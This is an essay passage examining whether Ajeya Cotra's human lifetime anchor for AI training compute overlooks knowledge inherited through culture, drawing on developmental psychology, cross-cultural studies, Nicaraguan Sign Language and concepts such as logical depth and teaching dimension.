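# Does the human lifetime anchor leave out the computation people inherit through teaching and culture?

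## What does the human lifetime anchor count, and what does it leave out?

The human lifetime anchor is a rough estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic and social effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is based on the human brain, which performs perhaps 1e24 operations in the about three decades it takes an infant to become a capable adult. If engineers could build a system that learns as efficiently as a child does, training it should take roughly the same number of operations.

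The anchor comes from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when a developer could first afford the computation to train TAI. Past trends in hardware, software and spending help with the question of price, but the amount of computation required is unknown. To estimate it, Cotra turned to biology, since the human brain is the only working example of a general intelligence. She made six estimates, or anchors, of which the lifetime anchor is the lowest. The highest is the evolution anchor, the hypothesis that training TAI takes about as much computation as all nervous systems performed over evolution. The report was a draft, and Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released it, that the particular numbers were still in flux.

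The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. People write large quantities of FLOP in powers of ten, so 1e24 is a 1 with 24 zeros after it. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude (OOM), so 1e27 is 3 OOM above 1e24.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A neural network starts in a random state. It classifies a photo as a dog or a cat, then adjusts its internal wiring to do better on similar photos, and repeats this perhaps a million times. Running the network means using the finished wiring on one new photo.

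Older forecasts, by Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others, asked when a computer powerful enough to run a program like the brain's would become cheap. In an interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that these forecasts expected AI too soon because they underestimated what it would take to find the program. She also gave a more precise test for transformative AI (TAI), which is that the economy grows ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a stand-in for TAI, she considers a single trained model that would have this effect if many copies were deployed.

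### One brain for a billion seconds

The calculation multiplies a speed by a time. The speed is 1e15 FLOP/s, based on research by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse before neurons dominated the total. Cotra told Filan that the speed estimate is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and that it is the most important number in the model because every anchor uses it.

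The time is a billion seconds, about 32 years, which is Cotra's figure for how long an intelligent person takes to get from infancy to peak productivity. (Starting the clock at conception would make no material difference.) So:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

This is a modest number by the standards of AI. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, the most of any training run in 2019. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24, more than a human lifetime. PaLM did not set off anything like an industrial revolution, so 1e24 FLOP was not enough to do so, at least with the methods of 2022.

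The sum covers everything the brain does over those years, including sleeping, learning to walk, and the learner's side of education. A student who spends 100 hours learning calculus uses about 3.6e20 FLOP at Cotra's rate. The 1e24 total includes that computation but not the work mathematicians did over centuries to develop calculus.

### The thousandfold adjustment

Cotra multiplies the brain's 1e24 FLOP by about 1,000, which gives a median of about 1e27 FLOP, and spreads a wide distribution around that, with a long tail of higher values. (Epoch AI's summary can mislead because it gives 1e27 as the result of plugging in the brain's numbers, when that result is 1e24.) She then discounts amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have built TAI by now if it were so cheap. This raises the median to about 1e28.

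By her own account the 3 OOM shift is somewhat arbitrary. She has four reasons for making it:

1. Existing models need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of StarCraft, and OpenAI's system for the game Dota on 200 lifetimes. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, also took in far more text than anyone could read.
2. The size of a model affects the bill twice. A bigger model costs more for every second of experience, and it has more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which take more data to fill in. A model 1 OOM bigger therefore needs about 2 OOM more training computation.
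3. Engineers compare worse with nature at making things than at running them. A brief investigation by Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers, found that human artefacts cost about 3–5 OOM more than their natural counterparts to manufacture, but only 1–3 OOM more in energy to run. Cotra thinks the computation of a lifetime is more like the cost of manufacture.
4. Babies may come with priors, expectations built in by evolution, about faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects or simple physics. Developers would have to find out by trial and error how to build these in, or else let the model do extra learning at the start to catch up.

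Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. The point about how much data models need comes from observing real training runs. The comparison with manufacturing is a loose analogy. It depends on thinking of growing up as building a brain and adult thought as using it, though the same brain is running the whole time.

The list includes what evolution supplies through the genes, but not what parents, teachers and books supply. Cotra's description of how the lifetime anchor might turn out to be right has the same gap. In one route, researchers design a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby, perhaps by hard-coding intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and a proclivity for learning languages. Children inherit that proclivity through their genes, but they learn a language from people who already know it.

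When Cotra explained the anchor to Filan, she said that if researchers could write down the baby's development algorithm, they would not need to write down the content of an adult brain, because the system could learn that content quickly. But a child learns much of that content from people who mostly learned it from others.

Cotra does consider teaching in the same part of the report. While discussing how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance, she remarks that small children mostly seek the short-term approval of adults. Adults approve of homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later, so the child need not wait years for feedback. Cotra uses this as an analogy for training AI on human ratings. The analogy is one of her reasons for thinking that some of the other anchors could require less computation, but it is not part of the lifetime calculation.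 She also told Filan that she had heard, but did not believe, the argument that the right curriculum would let a model learn the basics quickly and then learn more efficiently by itself.

Both passages are about how much computation teaching might save the learner, and neither covers the computation other brains did to produce the knowledge being taught.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which Cotra compares the computation used by a model with the computation used by its training environment. She thought the model's share would probably dominate, though she did not consider this clear. Her view is easy to accept when the environment is a simple game or a file of text. It is harder to accept for a child, whose environment includes other people with brains that each run at the same 1e15 FLOP/s as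 the child's.

### The objection as an argument

To state the objection, it helps to distinguish asocial learning, which is learning by one's own trial and observation, from social learning, which is learning from other people and their products. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* gives an example of asocial learning in toddlers who try to put clothespins on a cat, an idea that nobody gave them. A child who asks a question or follows a pointing finger is learning socially, and so is a student alone with a textbook.

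Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique, such as modern mathematics, that people improve over generations until no individual could have produced it alone. Inherited computation is the work other brains did to produce results that a learner receives without repeating that work. It excludes evolution's priors, because natural selection, rather than brains, produced them.

The argument then goes:

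1. What a competent adult can do depends on results that other brains computed.
2. The lifetime anchor counts the computation of one brain.
3. So the lifetime anchor understates the computation that adult competence costs.
4. So forecasts built on the lifetime anchor come too early.

Hardly anyone would deny that a person's brain depends on other brains to some extent, since no child invents English. The much stronger claim that a human brain without any inherited culture would achieve very little needs evidence about what people can work out alone. The multiplication above is enough to show that the anchor counts one brain.

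Whether the anchor understates the computation behind human competence depends on what is counted. An estimate of 1e24 FLOP is fair for one more educated adult in a society that already has schools and libraries, give or take the teachers' time. It is much too low for everything that made such an adult possible, just as a baker's list of flour, wages and the oven leaves out the generations of farmers who turned wild grass into wheat. Both the smaller and the larger estimate can be right, but the objection depends on the larger one.

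Concluding that the forecasts are too early requires the further premise that AI developers would have to repeat the work that a child inherits. Nothing in the first three steps supports this. A developer who trains a model on textbooks does not have to repeat the discoveries in them, any more than a student does. Karnofsky seems to assume this, since one of the tasks he sets for a transformative system is to learn science from teachers, textbooks and homework as effectively as a human can. If AI systems inherit human culture as children do, the anchor leaves out the same work for both, and the omission does not distort the forecast.

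The premise could still be partly true. Models might absorb less from human records than a child does from human company. Karnofsky's list also includes advancing science, which means producing results that are not in any textbook yet. It is hard to say how much extra computation this would add, partly because Cotra did not build her factor of 1,000 from separate components, so it may already allow for some of the missing work.

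The track record of the report's forecast does little to settle the last step, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight and the forecast date came mostly from the other anchors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the report's timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible and about twenty years too late. The objection predicts the opposite error, a forecast that is too early.

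## How much can a human brain work out without inherited culture?

The objection to the lifetime anchor assumes that a competent adult's abilities depend on results that other brains computed. The cleanest test would be to raise healthy children with food and affection but no culture, and see what they could do at 32. That experiment would be unethical, and it may not even make sense, because the people who gave the children affection would also talk to them. Researchers have instead studied people who lack part of the cultural inheritance, such as toddlers who have not had time to receive most of it, adults who know few number words, and deaf children who grow up without a language.

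Children found after years of isolation are weak evidence of what a human brain can work out without culture. A child whom adults have abandoned or locked away has usually also gone without proper food, exercise and comfort, and this deprivation harms the brain. If the child cannot speak or count at ten, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing culture or the damage. Some parents may also have abandoned a child because of an existing disability. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) hypothesize that a child growing up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills, but they did not observe this.

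### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann and colleagues compared small children with apes to decide between two explanations of human cleverness. The first is that a bigger brain is better at everything, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. The second, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that small children have special skills for learning from people, and most other human abilities come later, from what children learn by using those skills.

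Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and copying a solution someone had just demonstrated.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The widest gap was in copying a demonstrated solution, which 86% of children did successfully, compared with 10% of chimpanzees and 7% of orangutans. Chimpanzees were better than children at using the stick (74% against 23%).

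At Cotra's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, a child of two and a half has performed about 8e22 FLOP. Ape brains are about a third the size of human ones, so if computation scales with size, a ten-year-old chimpanzee (the average age in the study) has performed about 1e23. The children and chimpanzees also scored similarly on tasks with objects. This comparison is weak evidence, because the scaling is a guess and the two species start life with different priors.

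*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects to such comparisons in general. Experimenters typically test the apes in cages and the children outside them, and the groups also differ in age and in preparation for the tasks. Herrmann and colleagues did test apes through a mesh panel. They reply that their apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and that boldness did not predict an ape's social score. The objection also weakens the finding of a gap on social tasks more than the finding of a tie on physical ones. If the cages held the chimpanzees back on the physical tasks too, the chimpanzees would have beaten the toddlers without that disadvantage.

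The children had already absorbed some culture, since they had been talking for about a year. The study also doesn't show what an older child could work out alone. Herrmann and colleagues concede that their results can be read another way. The children did better than the apes on causal tasks that called for a judgement before acting, so the distinctively human skill could be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds, and a person could use that skill alone.

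### Copying a hook and inventing one

A task with a pipe cleaner clearly shows the gap between copying and inventing. In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) asked children to get a small bucket out of a tall, transparent tube. Children aged four to seven chose a hooked tool when they were offered a choice of tools, but children aged three to five who had only a straight pipe cleaner consistently failed to make a hook.

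Older children do better, but many still fail. In the studies of British children that Rawlings (2022) reviews, fewer than a tenth of those under five made a hook, about half of seven- and eight-year-olds got the bucket out, and almost a third of 11-year-olds failed. Most children succeeded after watching somebody do it, so poor dexterity was not the problem. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* notes that the children had handled the wire beforehand and learned that it keeps its shape, so ignorance of the material was not the problem either.

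The website Cognition and Culture describes similar success rates among Bushman children in Africa, who have fewer ready-made tools than children in rich countries. According to *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, Bushman children also rely less on direct instruction and have more need to make the things they play with. Lack of practice at making tools may therefore not explain the results for children in rich countries.

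However, the task is short. In a later study with the same apparatus, *It's not who you know*, children had up to three minutes, which is about 2e17 FLOP at Cotra's rate. A child who fails in three minutes might succeed in an afternoon, and *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* acknowledges that children may eventually discover alone some of what they normally learn from others. The hook task is therefore good evidence that a demonstration shortens the search for a solution, but poor evidence that a brain could never find the solution without one. The older children's success is also hard to attribute to their own reasoning, because by age ten they have seen many hooks.

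### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no exact number words in their language, even though counting seems like something a clever adult could invent without being taught. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) established the lack of number words in *Number as a cognitive technology* by laying out spools of thread and asking speakers how many there were. When the researchers added spools one at a time, every speaker used the word *hói* for a single spool. When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

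Before this naming task, the researchers had given matching tasks to 14 adults, most of the adult population of one village. An experimenter set out spools, and the villager tried to put out the same number of balloons. The villagers got 54 of 56 trials right when they could place the balloons alongside the spools. They got only 24 of 56 right when the line of spools was at right angles to the balloons, and 24 of 56 when the experimenter hid the spools behind a folder. Nine of them also tried to match spools that the experimenter dropped one by one into an opaque cup, and got 12 of 36 right.

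The Pirahã understood that a match has to be exact, but could not reliably reproduce an exact number elsewhere on a table or from memory. An earlier study by Peter Gordon had found errors even when the objects lay side by side, which suggested that people without number words lack the idea of an exact quantity. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's materials caused these errors, because he used AA batteries on an uneven surface and they may have rolled.

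The Pirahã also do without money, units of measurement and records of age, so their lack of number words is not the only possible cause. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, addressed this problem by comparing adults within one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Of 30 adults, half could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20, and half could count past 40. They matched rows of pebbles, and the experimenter added pebbles after a correct answer and removed them after a wrong one (Association for Psychological Science, *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*). When the rows lay at right angles, the low-counters lost track between 7 and 11 pebbles and the high-counters after 28. People switched from exact matching to estimating when the rows reached the highest number they could count to, or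 sooner.

Pitt and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact numbers possible. People weren't randomly assigned to learn number words, and those who count high may also have had more practice with exact amounts. The low-counters also got only 70% right with more than five pebbles when the rows lay side by side, a task at which the Pirahã, who have no number words, were nearly perfect.

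Other evidence is mixed. da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, cite research on Indigenous Australian children which suggests that an understanding of exact number can develop with little formal teaching. They also tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with twenty number words, who did about as well as 12 Portuguese speakers on non-verbal tasks. This fits the idea that number words help, but the tasks stopped at 20, so they could not show how people handle quantities they have no words for.

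The Pirahã and Tsimane' participants were adults, so their brains had already done much of the computation that the lifetime anchor counts. Some of them still could not count, which many small children elsewhere learn to do from rhymes. But somebody who never needs to know whether there are eight or nine of something has little reason to invent counting, so these adults may have been able to work out more than the studies found they had.

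### An extra year of school

Studies of schooling have found less dramatic effects in much larger samples. In 2018 Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled studies that try to separate the effect of school from the tendency of able children to stay in it. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that they used 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. An extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points (the standard deviation is 15).

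The size of the effect depends on the stage of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports pooled estimates of 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. It also argues that the higher-education figure is the least secure because, unlike the other two, it does not come from natural experiments.

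Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with different areas making the change at different times, more or less at random. As *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* explains, this natural experiment let researchers compare young men who had to stay in school with others who could leave. They used scores from the test that men took at 19 on entering military service. Across more than 100,000 men, an extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points on average.

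A teenager's brain performs about 3e22 FLOP in a year at Cotra's rate, whether in a classroom or on a fishing boat. The extra points therefore came from the material the learner's brain worked on, which in school is mostly other people's results, and not from extra computation by the learner. This is the objection's premise on a small scale, tested with a better design than any of the cross-cultural studies used.

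Multiplying 3.7 by the number of years in school would not give the contribution of culture, because everyone in the Norwegian comparison had at least seven years of school and spoke a language. Researchers also dispute whether school improves general ability or only the particular skills that raise test scores. This dispute matters less for the lifetime anchor than for psychology, because particular skills are a large part of what people inherit through teaching and culture.

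### Twenty-seven men in Darien

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, uses lost explorers to show how little intelligence achieves without local knowledge. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain who set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854, against the advice of the indigenous Cuna. When their fishhook broke they could not catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

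These were experienced frontiersmen with adult brains, and they could cooperate and talk. They lacked the knowledge that generations of Cuna had worked out about that forest. Still, this is one story with no control group, and Henrich chose it because it went badly. Hungry and poisoned men are also in no condition to do research. With good health and ten years, they might have worked out a good deal, though perhaps not soon enough to survive the first month. Henrich also claims that humans would lose a survival contest there to monkeys from elsewhere, but that is a guess.

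Another of his examples is the traditional practice in the Americas of adding wood ash to maize meal. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body could not otherwise get from the maize, and so prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked people why they added the ash, they said it was their custom and was not necessary. They had inherited the solution without the reasoning that might let them find it again.

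### Deaf children who built a language

Language is perhaps the largest single thing a child inherits, yet children can largely build one themselves. Deaf children in hearing families often cannot learn the speech around them, and many never encounter a sign language. Unlike children kept in isolation, they may have ordinary care and company. They communicate with gestures they invent, called homesign. Their relatives use these gestures with them but never with each other, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, so a homesigner has no community of fellow signers.

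One person's homesign has some features of a language but lacks others. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* illustrates this with descriptions of motion. Falling snow has a path (downward) and a manner (fluttering). Hearing people tend to gesture both in one movement, while children learning an established sign language string separate signs together. Homesigners can express one element alone, as one did by wiggling his fingers in place to show snowflakes fluttering, but they do not usually combine the elements in sequence. In one study, Turkish homesigners merged path and manner in about half of their descriptions and gave only the path in about 35%.

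In Nicaragua, such children developed a shared sign language once they could meet. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other until a school in Managua began to bring them together in the 1970s. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* dates the school's founding to 1974 and reports 25 deaf pupils that year, 125 in 1981 and 251 in 1983. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* gives 1977 as the founding date. The teachers taught lip-reading in Spanish but let the children sign outside the classroom. On the school bus and in the playground, the children settled on shared signs and consistent ways of using them, which became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

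The first cohort of Nicaraguan signers had nobody to learn a sign language from, and *Constructing Complexity in a Young Sign Language* notes that they were also older when they arrived. Children who came later found older pupils already signing, and the language kept developing. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* traces a change in how signers show which character in a story is acting. If a signer acts out walking and then eating without marking a change of character, a viewer may think the same character did both. Signers can prevent this by naming each character or by giving each one a place in the space in front of them. Over time, Nicaraguan signers moved from naming towards using space.

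The Managua case counts against a strong form of the objection, that a brain without inherited language could do almost nothing towards creating one. A few hundred young people there produced a new language within a few cohorts, rather than continuing to gesture as they had at home. This makes the case useful for estimating how much computation rediscovery takes. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes another new sign language, Cena, which arose within a single village.

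But no single child built Nicaraguan Sign Language. A homesigner can use a whole lifetime's computation and still have less than a full language. The children also inherited much besides language, including families, a school and the gestures of the hearing people around them. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) examined whether the grammar of questions had grown from these gestures. They compared the facial and body movements that 34 signers from three cohorts and 16 hearing Spanish speakers made when asking questions.

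Evolution may also have prepared children to create languages but not calculus, so the sign language that children developed in Managua is not good evidence that a few hundred children could reinvent mathematics by the time they left school.

There is also evidence that homesigners can miss something most people come to understand in childhood, that somebody can believe a thing that is false. For instance, a person may think a toy is still in its box after someone else has secretly taken it. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that for deaf adult homesigners, watching other people interact did not make up for the lack of language in developing this understanding. If that is right, language helps people to understand some things as well as to express them.

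### What is it that people inherit?

All sides accept that adults know a great deal they did not discover themselves. They disagree about what mental equipment a child uses to learn it, and how much that equipment could do alone. None of the positions gives a percentage of competence that one brain's computation explains. The learner's work and the inherited results depend on each other, so one cannot simply subtract either from the total, but the positions differ on which contributes more.

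The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker gives most credit to evolved individual reasoning. In 1997 he wrote that new things come about when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) quote this in *What Makes Us Smart?* and reject it. They point out that people have often made the same invention independently, as with calculus and the telephone, which suggests that the ingredients were already available. A defender of Pinker could answer that the ingredients were available to many people but very few put them together. If Pinker is right, one brain's computation explains a large share of competence, provided that evolution has equipped the brain well. The lifetime anchor's more serious omission would then be evolution's contribution, and culture would matter mainly as a stock of results that able people could partly rebuild.

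Henrich and Muthukrishna think that human brains grew so large mainly in order to learn from others and pass the results on. Natural selection made people inclined to trust what others do and good at choosing whom to copy. On this view, a lifetime's computation mostly goes into absorbing and applying what others have found. A brain with nobody to learn from, like those of the 27 Americans in Darien, would work well below its potential.

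The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that children acquire even the means of learning from others, including imitation, through culture. A baby can see an adult smile but cannot see its own face, so it has to learn which movement matches which sight. Heyes thinks it learns this from experience, such as adults copying its expressions back to it. She compares such skills to reading, a specialised skill that nobody thinks evolved through the genes. If she is right, the share that one brain explains is even smaller, because part of its efficiency as a learner is itself inherited from other people. Cotra hopes that researchers might write down a baby's development algorithm and let the system learn the rest, but the newborn's algorithm would then contain less than Cotra supposed, and the system would need something like parents to complete it.

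Nativists, who think that much of the mind's equipment is innate, reply that an ability is unlikely to come from culture if it appears early in childhood and in much the same way in every culture. Visual perception, for example, seems to have built-in expectations that objects hold together and that nothing can move them from a distance. Imitation is a harder case. The toddlers in the study by Herrmann and colleagues were far better than apes at copying, which the researchers take as a sign of evolved skills. But those toddlers had spent two and a half years among people who talked to them and played with them, so Heyes could accept the study's results and still hold that imitation is learned from others. The children in Managua are harder for her to explain, since they created much of what, on her account, children acquire from others.

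Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, doubts that natural selection produced any special adaptations for passing on culture. He compares culture to epidemics, which spread through human bodies even though nobody thinks bodies evolved to spread them. Culture could likewise spread through minds that evolved for dealing with a few other people at a time.

Scott-Phillips applies this to experiments in which infants watch an adult tap a box before opening it, and then copy the useless tap. One explanation is that infants have an evolved bias to treat demonstrations as lessons about their culture. He replies that infants reliably copy the tap only when the adult is plainly trying to communicate. An infant who assumes that people communicate for a reason will conclude that the tap must be useful, even without a special bias towards culture.

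If he is right, people still inherit just as much, but a different kind of brain could receive it. The learner would need a general ability to work out what other people mean, and would pick up the culture as a by-product of a lifetime's computation spent on understanding them.

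## How does teaching save a learner computation?

A student can learn in an hour a theorem that took a mathematician ten years to prove, avoiding nearly ten years of work. In 1988, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, based a definition on this kind of saving. The survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his idea that the value of a message is the work its receiver does not have to repeat.

One of Bennett's examples is an ephemeris, a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets over a hundred years. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, since anyone could calculate the table from those, but it saves its owner a great deal of arithmetic. A long record of coin tosses, by contrast, is full of information because nobody could have predicted it, but it doesn't save its owner any work.

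Bennett's name for what the table has and the coin tosses lack is logical depth. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. To define it exactly, he writes the object as a string of binary digits, x, and imagines feeding random programs to a computer. P(x) is the probability that a random program prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps. The string is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if

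Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2^−b

If b is 20, this means programs that finish in t steps or fewer account for less than a millionth of the probability of getting x. Random typing produces short programs far more often than long ones, so depth is roughly the running time of the shortest programs that output x.

A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a tiny program prints it at once. Random strings are shallow too. The shortest program for one has to contain the whole string, and then it only has to copy it out. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since a short program can produce them but has to run for a long time. (Nobody has proved that there is no quicker short program.)

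Bennett also showed that no fast process can turn a shallow string into a deep one. If this carries over to people, and a student has deep knowledge after an hour's work, the depth must have come from other people or from the brain the student started with, because an hour is too short to create it. The comparison is loose, though, because nobody knows how to write down a person's knowledge as a string.

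Depth also doesn't measure how hard people actually worked. Bennett's example is old rocks, which contain evidence of their age but are not deep if a computer could quickly simulate their ageing. By the same reasoning, the failed approaches mathematicians tried while developing calculus add nothing to its depth. *Feasible Depth* points out that logical depth is not computable, so we can't simply calculate the depth of calculus and add it to the lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP.

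### Bits received and steps saved

A lesson usually supplies both information and computation, so the two are easy to confuse. *Organized Complexity* (2016) distinguishes a string's informational content from its computational content, which is its logical depth. A person can have all the information needed to answer a question and still be unable to work out the answer. Bennett calls this the irony of inscrutability in *Computation and Civilization* (2013), the slides for a talk. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has been able to do the calculation. Anyone who had done it could pass on the answer (win, draw or loss) in two bits.

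A made-up example shows how much computation teaching can save. Suppose a box has 40 on-off switches and opens at only one of their 2^40 (about 1.1e12) settings. A learner who tries the settings one by one may need that many trials, or about half as many on average.

Now suppose a teacher knows the setting, divides the switches into four groups of ten, and tells the learner when each group is right. Each group has 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, so the learner needs at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 trials. If the teacher instead reads out the whole setting, the message is 40 bits long and the learner needs one trial to check it.

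At one trial per second, and at Cotra's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s for a brain, the costs are:

| How the learner finds the setting | Trials, at most | Time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 1.1e12 | 35,000 years | 1.1e27 |
| Four groups, taught in order | 4,096 | 68 minutes | 4e18 |
| Being told | 1 | 1 second, plus the time to listen | 1e15, plus listening |

The blind search would take as much computation as about 1,100 of the lifetimes that the anchor counts. But the learner ends up with the same 40 bits in every case, so the amount of information cannot explain the difference in computation.

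The example is extreme because the box gives no clues. If a lamp on it glowed a little brighter for each correct switch, a learner could try the switches one at a time and finish alone in about 40 trials, so a teacher would save very little. Teaching saves the most computation when a half-finished solution looks no better than a wrong one. The pipe-cleaner task is a bit like this, since a slightly bent pipe cleaner doesn't lift the bucket at all.

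Much inherited knowledge is unlike the box. Sterelny (2023) notes in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* that foragers can often recognise hundreds of plant species, sometimes thousands, and know uses for many of them. An observant person could discover any one of these facts alone, but there are too many to discover them all. If each plant took 100 hours to work out, 1,000 plants would take 100,000 hours, or about 17 years of 16-hour days. The savings here only add up, one plant at a time, but the total is still more time than most people could spare.

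### Searching in order

The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a general version of blind search in 1973. It applies to any problem whose answer is easy to check. Levin search runs every possible program side by side, and gives a program that is L bits long a share of about 2^−L of the available time. If one of these programs finds the answer and checks it in t steps, the whole search will succeed within roughly

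2^L × t steps

Each extra bit in the program therefore doubles the computation needed to find it. A 40-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about 1e15 steps to find, and nearly all of those steps are used to run programs that don't solve the problem.

In 1989 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed building a learning machine around this search. He would give the machine a training sequence, a series of problems in order of difficulty. After solving one problem, the machine would store the solution under a short code, so that later programs could use it without repeating it in full. The search time would then depend on the length of the new part. A 40-bit program reached through four additions of 10 bits takes about 4 × 2^10 × t steps, as with the groups of switches. Solomonoff called the computation needed for the next step its conceptual jump size, and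 a good training sequence keeps every jump small.

There is a catch in storing solutions. A machine with 1,000 of them, all equally likely to be useful, needs about 10 bits to name one. A program that combines four of them is then 40 bits long again, and the learner is back where it started. So having the right concepts isn't enough, and a good deal of a teacher's help consists of saying which of them to use now. ("Try integrating by parts" is a short message, but a student may have spent an hour not thinking of it.)

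All of this assumes that answers take little computation to check, that the problem breaks into steps, and that somebody knows the steps. A teacher who can solve the problem but does not know how the solution is put together could read out the 40 bits but could not design the sequence.

### Two examples in place of thousands

Teachers often give examples rather than answers. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Goldman and Kearns defined the teaching dimension of a class of concepts as the number of well-chosen, labelled examples a teacher needs to rule out every concept in the class except the right one. It is set by the concept that needs the most examples.

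Suppose 1,000 positions lie in a row, and somewhere along it the label changes from "no" to "yes". The learner knows this much and wants to find where the change happens. There are three ways to go about it:

- If examples arrive at random, the learner can be certain only after seeing the last "no" and the first "yes". Drawing two particular positions out of 1,000 takes 1,500 draws on average.
- If the learner can choose which positions to ask about, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time. Since 2^10 is 1,024, about 10 questions are enough.
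- If a teacher who knows the answer chooses, two examples will do, the last "no" and the first "yes".

The gap is smaller for a learner who only needs to be roughly right. After 300 random examples, the stretch still in doubt averages about seven positions. The comparison also counts examples rather than computation, and in harder problems, finding the one rule that fits the examples can take a lot of computation.

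In Goldman and Kearns's model, the learner only has to choose a rule consistent with the examples it has seen, without guessing the teacher's intentions. But it must know what kinds of rule are possible. A learner that did not know the labels change only once would learn very little from those two examples.

Examples hardly help with some classes. Suppose that at most one of 1,000 positions is a "yes". A teacher can identify it with a single example, but if there is no "yes", the teacher has to show all 1,000 positions, because each "no" rules out only one possibility. A teacher who can talk can just say that there isn't one. Language can convey this sort of fact far more efficiently than demonstration, provided that the learner believes the teacher.

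Vladimir Vapnik, who helped to found statistical learning theory, looked at teachers who add explanations to the examples. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm: Learning using privileged information*, have the teacher supply something extra with each training example that will not be there in the test. A trainee radiologist might study old scans together with the pathologist's reports. Later the trainee will have to judge new scans without any report. (Distillation, in which one AI model learns from another's outputs, is a close relative.)

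In the theory, the extra material helps by showing which examples are odd. When no simple rule fits all the data, an ordinary learner's excess error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. If the extra material shows how badly each example breaks the rule, the excess error can at best shrink as 1/n. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 1% takes about 10,000 examples at the first rate and 100 at the second. Explanations that don't show which examples to distrust may not speed up learning at all.

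### A problem where half an answer is worth nothing

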